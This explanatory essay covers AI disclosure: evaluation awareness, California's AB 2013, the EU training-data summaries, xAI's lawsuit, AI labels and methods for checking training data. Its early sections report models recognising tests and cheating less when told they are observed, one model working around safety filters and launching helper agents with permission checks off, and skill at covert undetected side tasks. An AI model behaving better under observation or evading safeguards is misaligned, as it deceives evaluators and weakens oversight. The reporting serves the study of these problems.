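Developers have known about this for more than a year. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The same month, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One set of tests gave the model opportunities for blackmail and attempted murder. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model had recognised the scenarios and might have behaved differently outside them.

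Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the card gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test scores for this effect. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

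A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut this to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

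On the full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 percent. Yet peralice judged that the two models made false statements and exploited weak grading about equally often. A label showing the benchmark score would have made Fable 5.2 look three times as honest as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The comparison with and without the added line covers a single artificial task. If the pattern holds more widely, though, test results will tend to make the model look better than it is, and better enforcement of honest reporting won't correct them.

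Developers can also watch what a model does in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. Evidence from real work avoids much of the problem with tests, but outsiders can't collect it. Monitoring may also miss some behavior. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

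### Who is looking?

Kemper and Kolkman accept many of these limits but think the debate neglects the audience. In their view, openness can support accountability only when informed people are willing to examine a system and challenge it. They draw on fieldwork that followed eight models in government and industry over two and a half years. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions whose code anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that the model's openness made people contest its results less. That is only the developers' impression, but it suggests that openness can reassure people who have not checked the model themselves.

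A critical audience is hard to assemble because few people have the expertise, and a developer may replace a model before anyone finishes examining it. Even a capable audience can miss flaws. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* describes a flaw that went unnoticed for two and a half years in public code protecting hundreds of thousands of web servers, even though thousands of excellent computer scientists worked with the code and many businesses had good reason to want it secure.

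Software has since made expert reading less scarce, at least for code. Anthropic now sells a tool that scans programs for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. An automated reviewer might still share the blind spots of the system it reviews, a problem Kemper and Kolkman noticed among human reviewers. The US Congressional Budget Office used the same kind of simulation as Pensim2, which made it well placed to review the model but unlikely to question the method. The same concern applies to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 and its August risk report, which both include a review by Claude.

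Relying on experts also has a political drawback. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that openness about the algorithms governments use is meant to empower citizens but can leave them dependent on others. A critical audience of specialists may restrain a developer, but everyone else has to trust the specialists.

Defenders of disclosure can accept all this and still call disclosure a necessary first step. Shen and colleagues say this about personal data and copyright, while stressing that disclosure alone protects nobody. Whether it is necessary depends on the wrong in question. If a lending model's decisions treat someone unfairly, an auditor can often show this by comparing outcomes, without seeing the training data. But if a developer trains a model on a novelist's book without permission, her complaint is about the training itself. Testing the model may not help her, because a model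 can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, so she may need the developer to disclose what it used.

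## Do AI disclosure rules avoid these failures?

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a description of their training data as a whole, so this novelist could not use either law to find out whether a developer had used her book. These disclosures are more like the ingredients list on a food packet than the nutrition panel, because they cover what went into a model but not how well it performs.

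### What the two laws require

AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Anyone who builds or substantially modifies such a system for public use must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their own website before Californians can use it. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve required topics. They include:

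- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it, and how and why it cleaned it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is generated artificially

The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and a developer must post again after any update that materially changes performance. The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. It does not exempt small companies or models that anyone can download.

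The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025, so every summary has the same headings. Under the template, large developers name the top tenth of the internet domains they collected material from, ranked by the amount of content taken, which is far more specific than anything in AB 2013. The duty to publish a summary has applied to newly released models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Shen and colleagues put the maximum at 15 million euros or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover.

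### How a description became a summary

AB 2013 began as a stronger bill. The January 2024 version would have required "a description" of the datasets, and an Assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without one. Supporters added other aims as the bill advanced, including less bias, fewer false outputs, and better protection of privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation backed it because employers might use AI to evaluate workers.

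Opponents complained of vague definitions, technical difficulty and threats to trade secrets. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators responded by replacing "a description" with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give ranges instead of exact counts. The bill had this weaker wording by June 2024, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Later amendments limited the bill to generative AI. The law probably doesn't cover software that only scores job applicants, although such scoring was one of the Labor Federation's concerns.

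The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) pointed out that the statute never defines "high-level". The big developers have interpreted the term differently. OpenAI published a short document covering all its systems. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. Google's statement is about as brief and covers everything from its advertising tools to YouTube and the Gemini models. It acknowledges that some datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal or aggregate consumer information. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. It tries to address every item in the statute and gives some account of how the company acquired and processed its data.

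Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to give outsiders the information they would need to change how developers train models.

### What each goal would need

Much of the problem is in the law itself, because a developer could answer all twelve items honestly without answering the public's main questions. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a rule's stated aim and the information it requires. To measure this gap, they sort disclosures into levels and ask which level each aim would need.

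| Level | What an outsider gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the contents, sources and processing | Does this product use personal data at all? |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | An account of who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and how | Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Did the developer use my book? |
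| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, such as a random sample | Does the data represent the public? |
| 2c. Full access | All of it | Any of the above |

AB 2013 and the EU summary only require developers to describe their training data. Suppose a Californian wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her old blog, which mentions her illness. AB 2013 entitles her to learn whether the datasets include personal information. For a model trained on much of the public web, the answer is almost certainly yes, so she still wouldn't know whether her blog was used. To find out, she would need membership access, a way to check whether specific data was in the training set. No current policy requires developers to provide it.

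The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, have the same weakness. They require training data to be "sufficiently representative", but an auditor could not confirm this from a description and would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even representative data does not guarantee an unbiased model, as the example of the re-weighted loan records showed.

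### Who would check?

A vague summary is hard to disprove because someone who can only query a finished model cannot tell how many data points it was trained on, whether the people in the data consented, or what the developer paid its data workers. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires developers to disclose and what anyone checks or penalises.

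AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Matching the EU's 15 million euro fine would take thousands of violations, though the total would depend on how courts count violations. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties.

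California has taken some steps to build enforcement capacity. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. But a bill to create a team of AI specialists in the Attorney General's office stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters. The state had not enforced AB 2013 by January 2026, when *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) described the law as modest on its face. Weil and colleagues included a lack of enforcement capacity among the conditions under which they advised governments to look for another instrument.

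Developers also have a reason to stay vague. A developer that admits to using unlicensed books gives evidence to people who might sue it for copyright infringement, and the damages could be much larger than any penalty for a poor summary.

A copyright case against Meta shows how hard such disclosures are to check, even in court. Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material for its AI tool. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer this "seems rather fanciful to me". The plaintiffs had lawyers and a judge who could question the company, but nobody routinely examines a summary on a website in this way.

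### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that it takes trade secrets without compensation. Datasets, the complaint argues, are "valuable precisely because they are not public", a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

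In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. He also criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

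The suit puts California in an awkward position, because the state says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where bias might come from, but also defends the law by stressing how little it demands. The state says xAI has not identified a single trade secret that the company would have to publish. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. If the courts uphold AB 2013 because its summaries are so general, a law that required useful detail might be harder to defend.

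### One summary, three readers

The OpenAI summary would serve some readers much better than others, and the action cycle helps explain why.

A subscriber choosing a chatbot will probably never see OpenAI's summary, which is on a help page named after a section of the California Civil Code that few people visit before they subscribe. Reading it would not help much either, because it describes all of OpenAI's systems together and so cannot help anyone choose between two of them. xAI's summary lists similarly broad categories. The subscriber may also have no real alternative, since Shen and colleagues suggest that every model that writes good news copy may have needed copyrighted material in its training. They call this problem the impact gap, meaning that accurate disclosure does not change how developers and users behave. OpenAI's summary does include one fact that subscribers can act on,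 which is that they can stop the company from training on their data.

An author who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on her book has a strong reason to find its summary and read it closely. But "publicly available" data and data from partners could each include her book, and the fact that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018 does not rule out older works. Disclosure fails here because the summary leaves out the information she needs, and a better layout would not supply it. An EU summary might give her a lead if it names a website known to host pirated books. To get an answer, she would probably have to sue, as the writers in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* did before a court let them inspect training data.

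Disclosure works best for companies buying a model. They have lawyers, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, points out that firms in regulated industries may be liable for breaches of copyright or medical privacy. A company that reads Google's admission about copyrighted material can ask Google to promise to cover its legal costs, and can take a large contract elsewhere if Google refuses.

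But large buyers were getting such promises without the law. The same brief cites offers by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to protect customers against intellectual-property claims, all announced by the end of 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced. The companies best able to use a summary may therefore need it least, while a smaller firm that cannot negotiate might gain more. In either case, a developer that promises to pay legal costs takes on the risk but does not have to change what it trains on.

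### Studies of AI labels

There is little direct evidence on whether labels change how people choose AI systems. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed each participant two prototype labels in the style of the EU energy label. The labels described image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. They gave each classifier a letter grade and listed its accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness.

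The interviewees liked that they could take in the main facts quickly, and the researchers counted more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions. But several people found the labels confusing. One took "robustness", which here meant accuracy on corrupted images, to mean that the model rarely made things up. Some thought the labels were too technical for people without AI training, while experts wanted more detail.

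The letter grades also hid a judgement about how much accuracy should count against energy use and speed. The classifier graded A was right on 63 percent of test images, and the one graded C on 81 percent. The C model used 2.7 times as much energy per image and took nearly twice as long, which the grading formula penalised heavily. A hospital choosing software to read scans would probably want a different formula. Fischer and colleagues' software lets users set their own weights, which interviewees liked, but two buyers with different settings could then see different grades for the same model.

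The interviewees hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they needed from AI, but after seeing the labels they began to weigh it against accuracy. Calorie counts at Starbucks had a similar effect, where the posted number seemed to work as a reminder. This suggests that whoever chooses the items on a label has some influence over what buyers care about.

The study recorded opinions, so it cannot show that anyone would choose differently. The participants had volunteered after seeing an advertisement about AI labels, and five had previously worked with at least one of the researchers. Fischer and colleagues cite two studies of a related idea, seals that certify an AI system as trustworthy. One found positive effects and the other found none. None of these studies tested a summary of training data.

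The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, measures how much the developers of large models disclose. Its December 2025 edition found that the category covering training data and computing power was "the least transparent", as quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. That edition appeared just before AB 2013 took effect, so it offers a baseline for judging whether the law leads companies to publish more, though not whether the extra disclosure does any good. Shen and colleagues note that it is unclear how each of the index's data indicators should affect privacy or copyright.

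### The case for the rules

AB 2013 is less than a year old, and the Commission has been able to issue fines for only a few months. Disclosure laws can improve after a weak start, as the food label did when the FDA added trans fat twelve years later. The EU template also gives researchers documents they can compare, which would be much harder if each company chose its own format.

The summaries can be useful even if few people read them, because journalists, academics and nonprofits can compare them, notice what a company has left out and explain it to everyone else, much as community groups did with mortgage data. This is the best argument for the rules, but it applies better to the EU's domain lists than to OpenAI's four broad categories, because intermediaries cannot interpret details that the developer never published.

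xAI turns the point about expert readers against the law. It says the readers who gain most will be its competitors, who could learn from even a partial account of its sources which data to collect. Rivals do have more expertise and more reason to read closely than most consumers. But the claim is hard to square with the summaries published so far, which are probably too general to help a rival very much. It would be stronger against a law that required full lists of sources. Some of what xAI would lose might also benefit the public, since Shen and colleagues suggest that more openness about data could help new companies enter the market.

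Competitors could also help enforce the law. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a rival drink. An AI company that lost customers to a competitor's false summary might have a similar motive to sue, but it might hold back if its own summary could be challenged on the same grounds.

### Proposed repairs

Shen and colleagues want each disclosure law to have a clear aim and require the information needed to achieve it. They want one agency to be responsible for each law, with enough staff and penalties proportional to the harm. Companies should file in a standard format on a common website, where intermediaries can find and compare the filings. They also warn against requiring facts that nobody can verify. These changes would bring AB 2013 closer to the EU's approach, but they would not tell the novelist whether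 her book was in the training data.

For that she needs membership access, which raises a technical problem. The obvious method, searching the training data for runs of words from the book, can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Testing the finished model can miss memorised passages. It can also give a false alarm, because a model can piece together fragments from elsewhere and reproduce, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data.

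One possible solution is a canary, a unique string of text that a publisher hides in a work before releasing it. If a model later appears to recognise the string, the developer almost certainly trained on that copy. The method cannot help with books already in circulation, and a developer might find and remove the canaries.

Another method is for the developer to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training, then prove mathematically that each step of training used only that data. The proof would keep the data secret, which would answer part of xAI's objection. But these methods depend on exact matches, so changing a few words of a book would give it a different fingerprint, and they still need a lot of computing power for large models.
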